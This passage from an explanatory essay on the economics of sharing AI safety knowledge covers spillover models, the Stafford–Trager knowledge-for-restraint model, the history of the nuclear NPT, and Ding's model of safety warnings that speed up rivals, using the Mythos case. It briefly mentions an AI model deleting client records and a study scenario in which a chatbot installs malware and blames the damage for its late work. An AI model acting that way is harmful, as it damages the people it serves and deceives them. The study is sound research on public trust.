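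| Spillover | Spending by each racer | Failure probability | Total cost to each | Spending if chosen jointly | Failure probability if chosen jointly | Total cost if chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.0% | 5.00 | 3.69 | 2.5% | 4.69 |
| 0.5 | 2.27 | 3.3% | 3.60 | 2.73 | 1.7% | 3.40 |
| 1 | 1.84 | 2.5% | 2.84 | 2.19 | 1.25% | 2.69 |

As the spillover rises from 0 to 1, each racer spends almost 40% less, yet its failure probability halves. Most of the fall in spending is a real saving, since racers that share their work don't have to do it twice, and racers that chose their spending jointly would also spend less. Free riding accounts only for the gap between the two spending columns.

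The equilibrium failure probability is twice the joint optimum even when no safety knowledge spills over, because each racer ignores the half of the loss that falls on its rival. With five racers, it would be five times the optimum. But in this example, the gain from sharing is much larger than the loss from free riding. Two selfish racers with full spillover each lose 2.84, while two that coordinate perfectly but share nothing each lose 4.69.

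### Does shared knowledge replace a firm's own spending?

Economists studied a similar problem after the US government began encouraging companies to pool information about attacks on their computers. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms, each spending money to prevent breaches of its own data. When a firm shares information, part of its spending also protects the other firm.

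In the simplest version, shared information is a perfect substitute for a firm's own spending. If two firms would each spend 3 without sharing, they need to spend only 2 each when both share half of what they learn. Each gets the equivalent of another 1 from its partner's information, so it is as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost.

Under other assumptions, sharing can raise or lower security. Gordon and colleagues give one formula for the chance of a breach under which sharing always improves security. With a loss of 100 and one unit of shared spending, the chance falls from 10% to about 7%. In another example with the same loss and sharing, it rises from 0.185% to 0.194%, because the firm cuts its own spending too much for the shared information to make up the difference. Both firms still gain, because they save more on security than they lose from the added risk of a breach.

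But if each firm can decide how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. A firm in this model loses nothing when its partner suffers a breach, so it gains nothing directly by helping. Helping also leads the partner to spend less on security, which leaves it with less to share in return. A firm may also win customers when a competitor suffers a breach, which is another reason not to share, but Gordon and colleagues deliberately left this out of the model.

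A shared loss can change this result. In the race with additive losses, suppose one racer commits to publishing all its safety work and its rival publishes nothing. The rival then stops spending on safety, and the publisher spends 3.69 for both. The publisher's total cost still falls, from 5.00 to 4.69, because the rival's failure probability drops from 5% to 2.5%. The rival does far better, with a cost of 1.00.

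Publishing only half of the work is worse for the publisher than publishing none, because the rival cuts its own spending until its failure probability is back at 5%, and the publisher's cost rises to 5.19. It is also not stable for both to publish everything. Each would have a cost of 2.84, but either could reduce its cost to 1.00 by no longer publishing and leaving all the spending to the other. So fear of a rival's accident can lead one racer to share even with a free rider, but it does not guarantee that both will share.

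Gordon and colleagues propose that an industry association charge each firm for its partner's actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy in return. The charge would give each firm a reason to prevent breaches at the other, which racers already have when either side's failure harms both.

Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005) by including customers in their model. Two competing firms first choose how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, then set their prices. Customers trust a firm more when they know that its competitor shares security information with it. But sharing can also drive customers away if news of a firm's weaknesses leaks. Next Generation Software Services, for example, broke with the government-sponsored reporting centre CERT in 2003 after accusing it of passing the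 firm's reports to third parties.

When one firm spends or shares more, it encourages the other to do more of both, as long as a competitor's spending doesn't take away too many customers. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) attributes the contrast between the two models to their different assumptions about shared information. In Gordon and colleagues' model, shared information substitutes for a firm's own spending, whereas in Gal-Or and Ghose's model it complements that spending by raising customers' confidence.

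Gal-Or and Ghose also find that firms share more when their products are closer substitutes. Sharing makes the competitor's product more attractive, so the competitor raises its price, and the firm that shared faces less pressure to cut its own. The benefit is greatest when price competition is most intense. If customers do not respond well to shared security work, the benefit disappears and neither firm shares anything.

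The second model fits failures that customers know and worry about. If a disaster has never happened, customers may not reward a racer for spending on safety or sharing safety knowledge, so the racer's main motive for doing either would be fear of the disaster itself.

### Where competition pays for safety research

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies the economics of spillovers to AI companies. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that competition supports research on frequent failures, such as chatbots stating false information as fact. A company that solved this problem would win customers, even if rivals later copied the method. Research on rare catastrophes does not reliably bring this advantage. Exploratory work is especially likely to be underfunded, because the company that does it pays a large upfront cost and others can use the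 ideas. In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine learning researchers said safety research should have a higher priority, although this does not show that spillovers explain its current priority.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar divide in a model that covers ordinary AI failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice, but not catastrophic risks. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. The provider's safety training protects all of them, while any further training by one firm protects only that firm. The provider may invest too little because the fees it can negotiate do not cover the full benefit of its work. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. Competition can therefore produce plenty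 of safety work when a firm keeps the benefit, but too little when others share it. Firms have even less incentive to invest in safety when outsiders bear the harm, or when, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, harms are delayed or hard to trace to their source.

Trout proposes requiring AI companies to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single insurer they jointly own. That insurer would pay for accidents at any of the companies, so it would keep much more of the benefit of safety research than one company could. But it would have less reason to fund speculative research with no bearing on the companies' existing products.

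### Why a laboratory might share safety findings but not capability findings

A client whose AI model can't do a job will switch to a competitor that shows its own model can. But suppose the model deletes the client's records. Such failures are rare, so a competitor can't easily show that its own model would never do the same, and the client may give up on AI altogether. A laboratory may therefore lose business when a competitor's model fails on safety, even though it tends to gain when that model lacks a capability. If this is right, laboratories have a selfish reason to share safety findings and keep capability findings private.

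Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested one part of this argument: whether people blame all AI systems for what one of them does. In the first of two experiments, 720 people read about either a chatbot or a human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software so that it could blame the damage for its late work. In the other, it followed normal procedure. Readers of the first version thought worse of that kind of assistant in general, and the effect was about the same for chatbots and humans.

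In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and the researchers asked people their opinion of all AIs or all humans. The bad behaviour still lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, but not of humans. Manoli and colleagues also cite 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues on mistakes in running government welfare programmes. An AI's mistakes affected people's views of other AIs more than a human official's mistakes affected their views of other officials.

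These findings support the idea that one AI failure can damage trust in other AIs, but they do not show that customers would leave a competing company. Participants judged fictional assistants on moral questions, such as whether an assistant would break the law, and did not choose between products. A customer who has used a competitor's model for a year without trouble may react differently.

Customers can also compare some aspects of safety directly. It is easy to show that one chatbot refuses harmless requests that another answers, so a better method for telling harmless requests from dangerous ones wins customers much as a capability would. Trout notes that published tests already let customers compare how often models make things up, but that business customers find it much harder to judge the wider risks of adopting a system. The case for sharing therefore applies best to rare and serious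 failures.

Even there, a shared reputation gives a company more reason to share safety knowledge than to acquire it. Trout describes an industry's reputation as a public good. A company that takes fewer precautions still benefits from its competitors' higher standards, so each company has a reason to leave the expense to others.

### Reasons to keep safety findings private

The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* sets out why a laboratory might do the opposite. Its author is confident that leading AI laboratories keep some safety research to themselves, but much less sure why, and suspects that lack of time and the effort of writing papers explain most of it. Several of the other possible reasons are commercial:

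- Business customers want reliable systems, so a laboratory with a private safety method can sell its product as the safer one.
- If governments tighten their rules, a laboratory that can already comply gains customers while others catch up.
- A method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, and competitors could copy it for that purpose alone.

All three reduce the giver's chance of winning, so the break-even rule applies. Suppose a finding cuts a rival's risk of disaster from 15% to 14% but lowers the giver's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. A selfish racer would keep it secret, because the break-even loss is only 3 points. If the finding cut the rival's risk to 5%, the break-even loss would be 26 points and the racer would share it.

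A laboratory that expects strict regulation has more reason to do safety research, but also more reason to withhold the results until the rules arrive.

Developers can see safety knowledge as a competitive asset even when accidents clearly harm people. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) reports interviews in the self-driving car industry in which employees regarded knowledge about the safety of autonomous vehicles as private and a source of competitive advantage, rather than as public. Records of crashes and near-crashes are expensive to collect, and they contain much of what a company needs to know to improve its cars. A competitor that received them would save money as well as prevent accidents.

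Findings that improve both safety and capability, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, are the hardest case. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) argues that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research. This overlap gives companies a commercial reason to do such research and a reason not to publish it. It also makes their motives hard to judge, because a company may withhold a finding to avoid speeding up dangerous work everywhere or to keep the benefit for itself.

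A laboratory may also withhold safety knowledge for reasons unrelated to a competitor's progress. If it publishes an effective but expensive safety method, it may face criticism for not using it, and if it describes a danger without a solution, it may alarm the public. These consequences hurt the publisher even if its competitors learn nothing useful, so the break-even rule should count them against publishing. Some findings, such as a working method for getting around a model's safeguards, are also dangerous to publish, but a laboratory could still share them privately with its competitors.

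Sharing safety knowledge privately carries a legal risk in the United States. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case may deter laboratories from collaborating on safety even if the fear is unfounded. He recommends government guidance and legal protection for joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, and exchanges of safety methods. These measures would remove one obstacle to sharing, but a laboratory that values its safety methods as a selling point would still have a reason to keep them private.

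Secrecy means that several laboratories must solve the same problem separately, and that some release models without protections a competitor already has. *On closed-door AI safety research* also considers a possible advantage of secrecy, that each laboratory has to build its own safety team. That team may understand its methods better than one that copies them, and the money spent on it cannot go to capability research. The spending model above captures part of this effect. Racers in that model spend the most on safety when no safety knowledge spills over, but they also have the most accidents, because the extra spending does not make up for what they fail to learn from each other.

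## Can shared knowledge be traded for restraint?

A racer may give its rival safety knowledge unconditionally, to prevent an accident. It can also offer the knowledge on condition that the rival stays out of the dangerous part of the race. Stafford and Trager model such a trade between two states. They took the idea from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes and inspects them to check that they are not building bombs.

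### How the trade works

Each state has a stock of knowledge, made up of discoveries that build on one another. The leader starts with more discoveries than the laggard, and the difference is the gap. Somewhere beyond the leader's knowledge lies a milestone, such as a transformative form of AI, but neither state knows how far away it is. Each period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
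2. Both states see who has made a discovery and who has caused a failure. Research can lead to either, both or neither.
3. If a state has reached the milestone, the race ends. From then on, the winner gains and the loser loses in every period.
4. Otherwise, the state that is ahead decides how many of its discoveries to share.

A new technology may prove harmful when a state first uses it. Such a failure harms both states equally and does not end the race. A discovery the leader shares carries no such risk for the laggard, because the leader has already tested it.

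Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery that doesn't reach the milestone, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so both move forward and the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, both states race from then on. Nothing else enforces the deal, so it lasts only if each state prefers it to racing.

### Why the gap can be too small or too large

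In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and its failures reduce each state's payoff by 0.25 on average. One in ten discoveries at the frontier reaches the milestone, after which the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each if both have it. The states value a payoff in the next period at 95% of one now, so an extra 0.45 in every future period is worth 8.55 now.

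In each period, a laggard that keeps to the deal expects to lose 0.25 from the leader's failures. It also has a 36% chance of receiving a discovery worth 8.55 and a 4% chance of losing 76 because the leader reaches the milestone. The expected total is about −0.212. After discounting, and allowing for the 4% chance that the race ends in any period, the deal is worth −0.212/(1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or about −2.4, to the laggard.

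That figure is the same at any gap, but the value of racing varies with the gap. Solving the game gives the payoffs below, which leave out the knowledge each state already has. The leader's payoffs are calculated just after it makes an ordinary discovery, when it must decide whether to share.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard keeps to the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader stops sharing |
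|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 | −4.7 | 43.9 | 43.1 |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 | −8.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 |

At a gap of 1, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. At a gap of 3, the laggard would accept the deal, but the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Both states accept the deal only at a gap of 2, where it halves each state's expected harm from failures, from 0.5 to 0.25 per period. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

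High stakes help to make the deal possible, because the leader will share its discovery to rule out defeat only if defeat would be bad enough. If the losing side lost only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would never keep to it. Even at a gap of 1, the leader would get 45.0 by keeping its discovery to itself and 43.9 by sharing it.

The outcome also depends on how useful ordinary discoveries are. If the other numbers stay the same, the value of a discovery to a state that has it alone has these effects:

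- Below about 0.33 per period, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being paid.
- Between 0.33 and 0.5, even a distant laggard would race, but the leader is willing to share however far ahead it is, partly to prevent the laggard's failures.
- Between 0.5 and about 1.03, the deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.
- Above 1.03, no gap makes the deal work.

### Why money can fail where knowledge works

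The leader could offer money instead of knowledge. Stafford and Trager find cases where either works, cases where only money works, and cases where only knowledge works.

A single payment in advance fails because the laggard can take the money and then resume its research. Regular payments can fail because the leader keeps moving ahead while the laggard stands still. Once the laggard is so far behind that it would not race even without payment, the leader has no reason to keep paying.

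A laggard that is paid to stay out of the race can expect the payments to end once it is too far behind to return. Suppose that it would give up for good at five discoveries behind, that it is now four behind, and that racing is worth as much to it as three payments. If the leader has an 80% chance of a discovery in each period, the laggard can expect only 1.25 more payments, so it resumes the race. The leader can predict this, so it may stop paying when the laggard is only three behind, since more money would buy only a short delay. The same reasoning applies at two behind and at each earlier stage, so the deal can fail from the start. If the leader's chance of a discovery were only 5% per period, the laggard could expect 20 payments and would stay out.

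Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because each transfer moves the laggard forward. The laggard's threat to resume the race is as strong after ten transfers as after one, so the leader still has a reason to share. Stafford and Trager also mention letting the laggard use the technology without learning how it works, for example through online access to an AI model. That would probably have the same weakness as money, because the laggard's own knowledge would not increase.

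### When the states cannot check on each other

The laggard might do research in secret while it collects the leader's discoveries. When Stafford and Trager account for this, some deals collapse, but others survive even though the leader cannot check. A secret discovery doesn't benefit the laggard until it uses it openly, and a failure would expose the research. If the milestone is far off, or failures are likely or damaging, cheating isn't worth the expense. Even a laggard that could never be caught might prefer free discoveries to paying for its own research.

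In a version of the model where the leader can hide its discoveries, it shares one at fixed intervals instead of after each success. This can also work, but bad luck may end the deal. A leader that is two discoveries ahead, has a 40% chance of a discovery each period, and must share one every three periods has about a 1% chance of going nine periods without a discovery. It would then have used up its lead and have nothing to share when the third handover was due. The laggard could not tell whether the leader was unlucky or cheating, and both would start to race.

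Stafford and Trager test these problems one at a time, so they do not show that a deal survives when neither side can see what the other is doing. They do argue that large-scale cheating would be hard to hide, because it requires hiring people and buying equipment. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries pause without trading knowledge, and the agreement lasts only while each would have time to respond to a secret advance, which in one example is until about month 19.

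It is also hard to agree on what counts as a discovery. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) objects that Stafford and Trager treat knowledge as an amount to hand over, when it consists of evidence and a way of drawing conclusions from it. A laggard could receive all the documents it was promised and still be unable to use them. Stafford and Trager set aside how to measure knowledge, but suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

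### If the leader shares only safety knowledge

The discoveries in this model include both technical designs and ways of using them safely. The model does not treat safety spending separately, but Stafford and Trager expect a deal would also reduce the pressure to cut corners, because one racer would have dropped out.

Safety knowledge alone would be a poor incentive for restraint in the example above, because a state that does no research has little use for knowledge that makes research safer. Suppose this knowledge eliminated every failure, but the leader shared no other discoveries. A laggard that stayed out would still face a 4% chance per period of losing 76, with nothing to make up for it, so staying out would be worth −34.5. At a gap of 2, racing is worth −4.7 even with the original failures and 0.9 without them, so the laggard would race in either case.

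Safety knowledge can even break a deal that already works. If it reduced the harm from failures by 40%, the leader would have less to fear from the laggard's research and would stop sharing its other discoveries. This is another case of risk compensation, with the leader responding to lower risk by abandoning the agreement. Both states would then do research, and each would expect to lose 0.3 per period to failures, up from 0.25 under the deal. Their expected losses would fall below 0.25 only if the knowledge reduced the harm from failures by more than 50%.

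Safety knowledge is a better reward for restraint if the laggard is still allowed to do something that is dangerous in itself. For instance, a country that has given up nuclear weapons but runs nuclear power stations gains from learning how to prevent reactor accidents, and so do its neighbours.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager test their argument on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of weapons technology to countries that did not have it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of them could build a bomb within a decade.

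The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967. The final text, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, committed members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade. Today there are only nine, although about 40 countries could build the weapons.

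Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. In their account, the nuclear powers made concessions because several countries were close to building a bomb, and most countries without nuclear weapons accepted the deal because they were not too close. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons.

The comparison is imperfect in other ways. The nuclear powers had already reached the milestone, so the treaty could not affect who reached it first. Many countries also had security guarantees from a nuclear-armed ally, which gave them another reason to do without their own weapons.

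Nuclear assistance was not originally offered in exchange for restraint. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union began sharing nuclear technology with allies such as France and China in the 1950s, before the two superpowers worked together to create the IAEA. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements and found very little evidence that concern about proliferation explained who received help. Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, argues that when the United States ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it was not committed to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons and was willing to help some that had not joined.

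The trade became more explicit after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Most major suppliers then made their help conditional on countries joining nonproliferation agreements. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) uses case studies of governments' decisions to argue that this condition persuaded countries to join the agreements, above all the NPT. According to Stafford and Trager, civilian help seems to have encouraged Egypt and Ukraine to do without nuclear weapons.

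Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) might have fewer weapons programmes even if the treaty had no effect, because countries with no interest in nuclear weapons lose least by signing. Signing therefore doesn't show that a country gave up a bomb it would otherwise have built. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* raises the possibility that statistics cannot settle whether the treaty has an effect.

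### Did civilian help spread nuclear weapons?

Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) studied the same kind of agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood. According to Stafford and Trager, however, the same study found that joining the NPT made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. Both halves of the bargain may therefore have worked as expected, with the knowledge making weapons easier to build and the treaty discouraging countries from building them.

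In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) compares countries year by year from 1954 to 2000 and questions whether nuclear power itself contributes to proliferation.

| Definition of an energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, with energy programme | Without energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

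The figure of 0.51% represents only four weapons programmes, so it is less alarming than it looks. After Miller adjusted for income and industrial capacity, countries with a reactor in operation or under construction had 40% higher odds of seeking weapons, but this difference was far too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Among countries that sought weapons, four of the nine with an energy programme obtained them, as did three of the eight without one. With so few cases, the data are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

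Miller suggests that nuclear power restrains countries from building a bomb as well as helping them build one. Intelligence agencies can watch an energy programme's reactors, scientists and foreign purchases, and the programme makes the country dependent on imports. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so sanctions could threaten many countries' electricity supply. A government determined to build a bomb may therefore do better without an energy programme. Israel and North Korea both secretly built reactors for their weapons.

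Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements to provide nuclear help, including training and research reactors. More than 20 countries in his data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller counted only countries that had a power reactor or were building one. General nuclear knowledge could therefore make weapons programmes more likely, while a power industry that depends on foreign fuel adds little to that risk or even reduces it.

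### Knowledge with two uses

The type of knowledge also matters. Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb*, found that an important cause of the spread of nuclear weapons was the transfer of sensitive knowledge and technology, such as bomb designs and the means to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. A supplier can sometimes withhold these while still offering civilian help. In the 1970s, the United States partly or completely blocked proposed exports of enrichment or plutonium technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or made the safeguards on them stricter. More recently, it made civilian nuclear agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan on condition that they give up making nuclear fuel, as Cleary describes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*.

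Without such a condition, a country can use permitted work to get close to the forbidden step. Iran boasted of having everything it needed for a bomb, including uranium enriched almost to weapons grade, while denying it would ever build one. According to The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, concedes that the nonproliferation system has failed to stop several countries from getting nuclear weapons, but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have".

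In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader cannot divide knowledge into safe and dangerous kinds, because each discovery builds on the one before. The leader shares old discoveries and keeps the newest, so the laggard moves closer to the milestone without catching up to the leader. The laggard will stay out of the race only while it values future discoveries more than a chance of winning. If its circumstances change, for example because a neighbour threatens it, it can resume the race with everything it has received.

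The leader can cut off reactor fuel but cannot take back knowledge, so fuel is better for restraining the laggard. Knowledge is better for holding the leader to its promise, because a laggard that the leader could make helpless would have no way to insist on further payment. Trading dual-use knowledge is therefore safest when the laggard also depends on something the leader can withdraw and the most dangerous knowledge can be kept out of the deal.

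## Can safety information make a rival speed up?

A laboratory that warns of a danger also reveals that its work has advanced far enough to find it, and advanced projects turn up dangerous findings more often than others do. The warning therefore gives a rival new reason to be careful, but also to think it is falling behind.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not plan to release the model to the public. It gave 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. The announcement also included test results showing that the model was better at coding than any before it, so it showed competitors Anthropic's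 progress as well as warning defenders. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing" (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*).

### The two messages in a warning

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the Mythos case to motivate a model of two laboratories. One of them, the sender, privately knows whether its research is advanced, meaning that it has passed a milestone but its rival could still catch up. It also knows whether its tests have found a dangerous capability. If they have, it can publish proof of the danger or stay silent. It cannot fake a warning, and the proof does not show whether the sender's research is advanced.

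Defenders respond to a warning by taking precautions, such as patching software. The rival sees only whether there was a warning, and then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up its next research effort.

In Ding's numerical example, tests find a danger in 20% of projects. The sender is advanced in 70% of those cases but in 10% of the others. Accelerating lowers the rival's payoff by 3, and by another 3 from added risk if the danger is real. It also raises the payoff by 10, but only if the sender is advanced. The table shows the two messages separately.

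| What the rival knows | Chance that the sender is advanced | Rival's expected gain from accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 22% | −1.4 |
| The danger is real | 22% | −3.8 |
| The danger is real, and the sender found it | 70% | 1.0 |

News of the danger alone would make the rival more cautious. But knowing who found it also makes the rival think the sender is more likely to be advanced, and here that outweighs the danger, so the rival speeds up. The rival would do equally well by speeding up or being cautious if it put the chance that the sender is advanced at 60%.

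The 70% figure is based on the assumption that every laboratory with a dangerous finding is equally likely to publish it. They are not equally likely, because an advanced sender loses 3 if its rival accelerates, while a less advanced one, whose lead is less valuable, loses only 1.

### Why advanced laboratories stay silent more often

Suppose a warning is worth 4 to the sender before costs. To publish it, the sender has to check the finding and remove details that attackers could use, which costs between 0 and 12, with every amount equally likely. If the rival accelerates with probability x after a warning, an advanced sender publishes when its cost is below 4 − 3x, and a less advanced one when its cost is below 4 − x.

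If the rival never accelerated, a third of each kind of sender would publish. A rival that saw a warning would then infer a 70% chance that the sender was advanced, and would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, only 8% of advanced senders would publish, against 25% of the others. The rival would then infer a 44% chance that a sender who published a warning was advanced, which is too low to justify accelerating.

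The equilibrium lies in between. Let b be the value of a warning to the sender, q the 70% chance and u the 60% break-even point, and let K_H and K_L be the losses of 3 and 1. When q is greater than u, Ding's first theorem gives

x = b/b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L)/(q − u)

or x = 1 if b is greater than b†. Here b† is 3 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 2/0.1, or 6.6, so the rival accelerates after 4/6.6, or 61%, of warnings. Among laboratories with a dangerous finding, 18% of the advanced ones publish it and 28% of the others do. A warning then means exactly a 60% chance that the sender is advanced, so the rival is indifferent between its two options.

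The rival does not have to choose at random. Ding gets similar results when rivals differ in how much it costs them to accelerate and the sender does not know its rival's cost.

If a warning would require spending 3, a less advanced sender publishes it and an advanced one stays silent, although both have the same evidence of danger. If a warning is worth 1 or less to the sender, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody publishes, because the rival would take any warning as a sign of an advanced project. Ding considers this outcome less plausible because less advanced laboratories have the most to gain from publishing a warning.

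The result reverses if the sender's lead is too large for the rival to overcome. News of the sender's progress would then discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have more reason to share it.

### Rewards for warning

In Ding's example, defenders' precautions lower the probability of a shared accident by 3 percentage points, and the rival's acceleration raises it by 4 percentage points. A warning therefore reduces risk if the rival accelerates less than 75% of the time. The sender's value of 4 includes 0.75 from its own lower accident risk and 3.25 from outside rewards, such as a subsidy or good publicity.

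The next table varies the reward. Without any warnings, there would be 3,600 accidents per 100,000 projects.

| Outside reward | Advanced laboratories that warn | Others that warn | Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | Change in accidents per 100,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −20 |
| 1.73 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −39 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −24 |
| 4.20 | 23% | 35% | 75% | 0 |
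| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +77 |

A larger reward produces more warnings, but it also makes the rival more likely to accelerate after each one. If the rival's behaviour stayed the same, warnings from advanced laboratories would increase proportionally more than warnings from others, so each warning would be stronger evidence of progress. The rival therefore accelerates more often, which deters just enough advanced laboratories to return their share of warnings to 60%. A regulator who checked only whether the warnings were accurate and who published them would see no change in quality, although the race had sped up.

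The first row illustrates that, in this model, warnings that laboratories publish only to avert a shared accident always lower the expected risk. A laboratory with no outside reward pays to publish a warning and may lose part of its lead, so it publishes only if it expects the warning to make an accident less likely, even after allowing for the rival's response.

With no reward, laboratories in this example publish only about 4% of dangerous findings because they ignore the benefit to everyone else, so a moderate reward helps. But if the sender's own stake in avoiding an accident is large enough, any reward adds risk.

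The guarantee does not cover a laboratory that gains customers or legal protection by warning, or one whose warning protects its own users while the rival's haste endangers other people. It also depends on the laboratory judging its rival's response correctly. If Altman was right that Anthropic's announcement was partly marketing, the guarantee would not apply to it. The announcement might still have made everyone safer, because in the table a warning that earns a reward below 4.20 is safer for everyone than silence.

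### A confidential channel

Suppose the sender can also report to defenders privately, without the rival finding out. The private report reaches fewer defenders and lowers the risk of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3. With the same outside reward of 3.25, the private report is worth 3.75 to the sender, compared with 4 for a public warning.

This option cuts the chance that the rival accelerates after a public warning from 61% to 8%. If the chance were higher than 8%, an advanced laboratory would lose more from the rival's response than the 0.25 it gains by going public, so every advanced laboratory would report privately. Only less advanced laboratories would then warn in public, and the rival would have no reason to respond, so a chance above 8% can't be an equilibrium. In equilibrium, some advanced laboratories still go public, and a public warning is still 60% likely to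 come from one.

Both kinds of laboratory report more. About 31% of advanced laboratories and 33% of the others now pass on a dangerous finding, and accidents prevented rise from 24 to 159 per 100,000 projects.

A private channel used alone can do worse than public warnings. If it replaced them in this example, it would prevent 125 accidents with the reward of 3.25. With no reward, it would prevent only 17, compared with 20 for public warnings. When rewards are low, the rival seldom speeds up anyway, so secrecy helps little and the private channel's smaller audience matters more.

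The choice of audience matters even more when laboratories are forced to report. Requiring every laboratory to publish its dangerous findings would add 200 accidents per 100,000 projects, because a warning would mean a 70% chance that the sender was advanced, and the rival would always accelerate. Requiring laboratories to give the same findings to all the defenders in confidence would prevent 600 accidents per 100,000 projects if nothing leaked. These figures assume that laboratories keep running the same tests, but a laboratory that has to report whatever it finds may prefer not to test.

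### Did the Mythos warning speed anyone up?

Nobody has shown that it did. Ding writes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives verified security workers access to AI models with fewer restrictions, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for them. Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, wrote that this appeared to be "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". But OpenAI had started the programme in February. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents the expansion as preparation for more capable models over the next few months, and does not mention Anthropic. Giving defenders better tools also differs from accelerating risky research, as the rival does in Ding's model.

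By June, some sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). OpenAI may have hurried, or it may simply have been close behind already.

Even if a competitor were proven to have changed its schedule, the change would be hard to attribute to the warning. Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement where anyone could read it, and *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported its contents on 26 March, 12 days before the official announcement. The April announcement gave test results alongside the warning, so competitors, unlike the rival in the model, did not have to infer Anthropic's progress from the danger alone.

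Some people in China treated the news as a reason to catch up. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China could not leave it in American hands alone. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai predicted China would have an equally capable model by the end of the year. Neither statement is evidence that any laboratory changed its plans.

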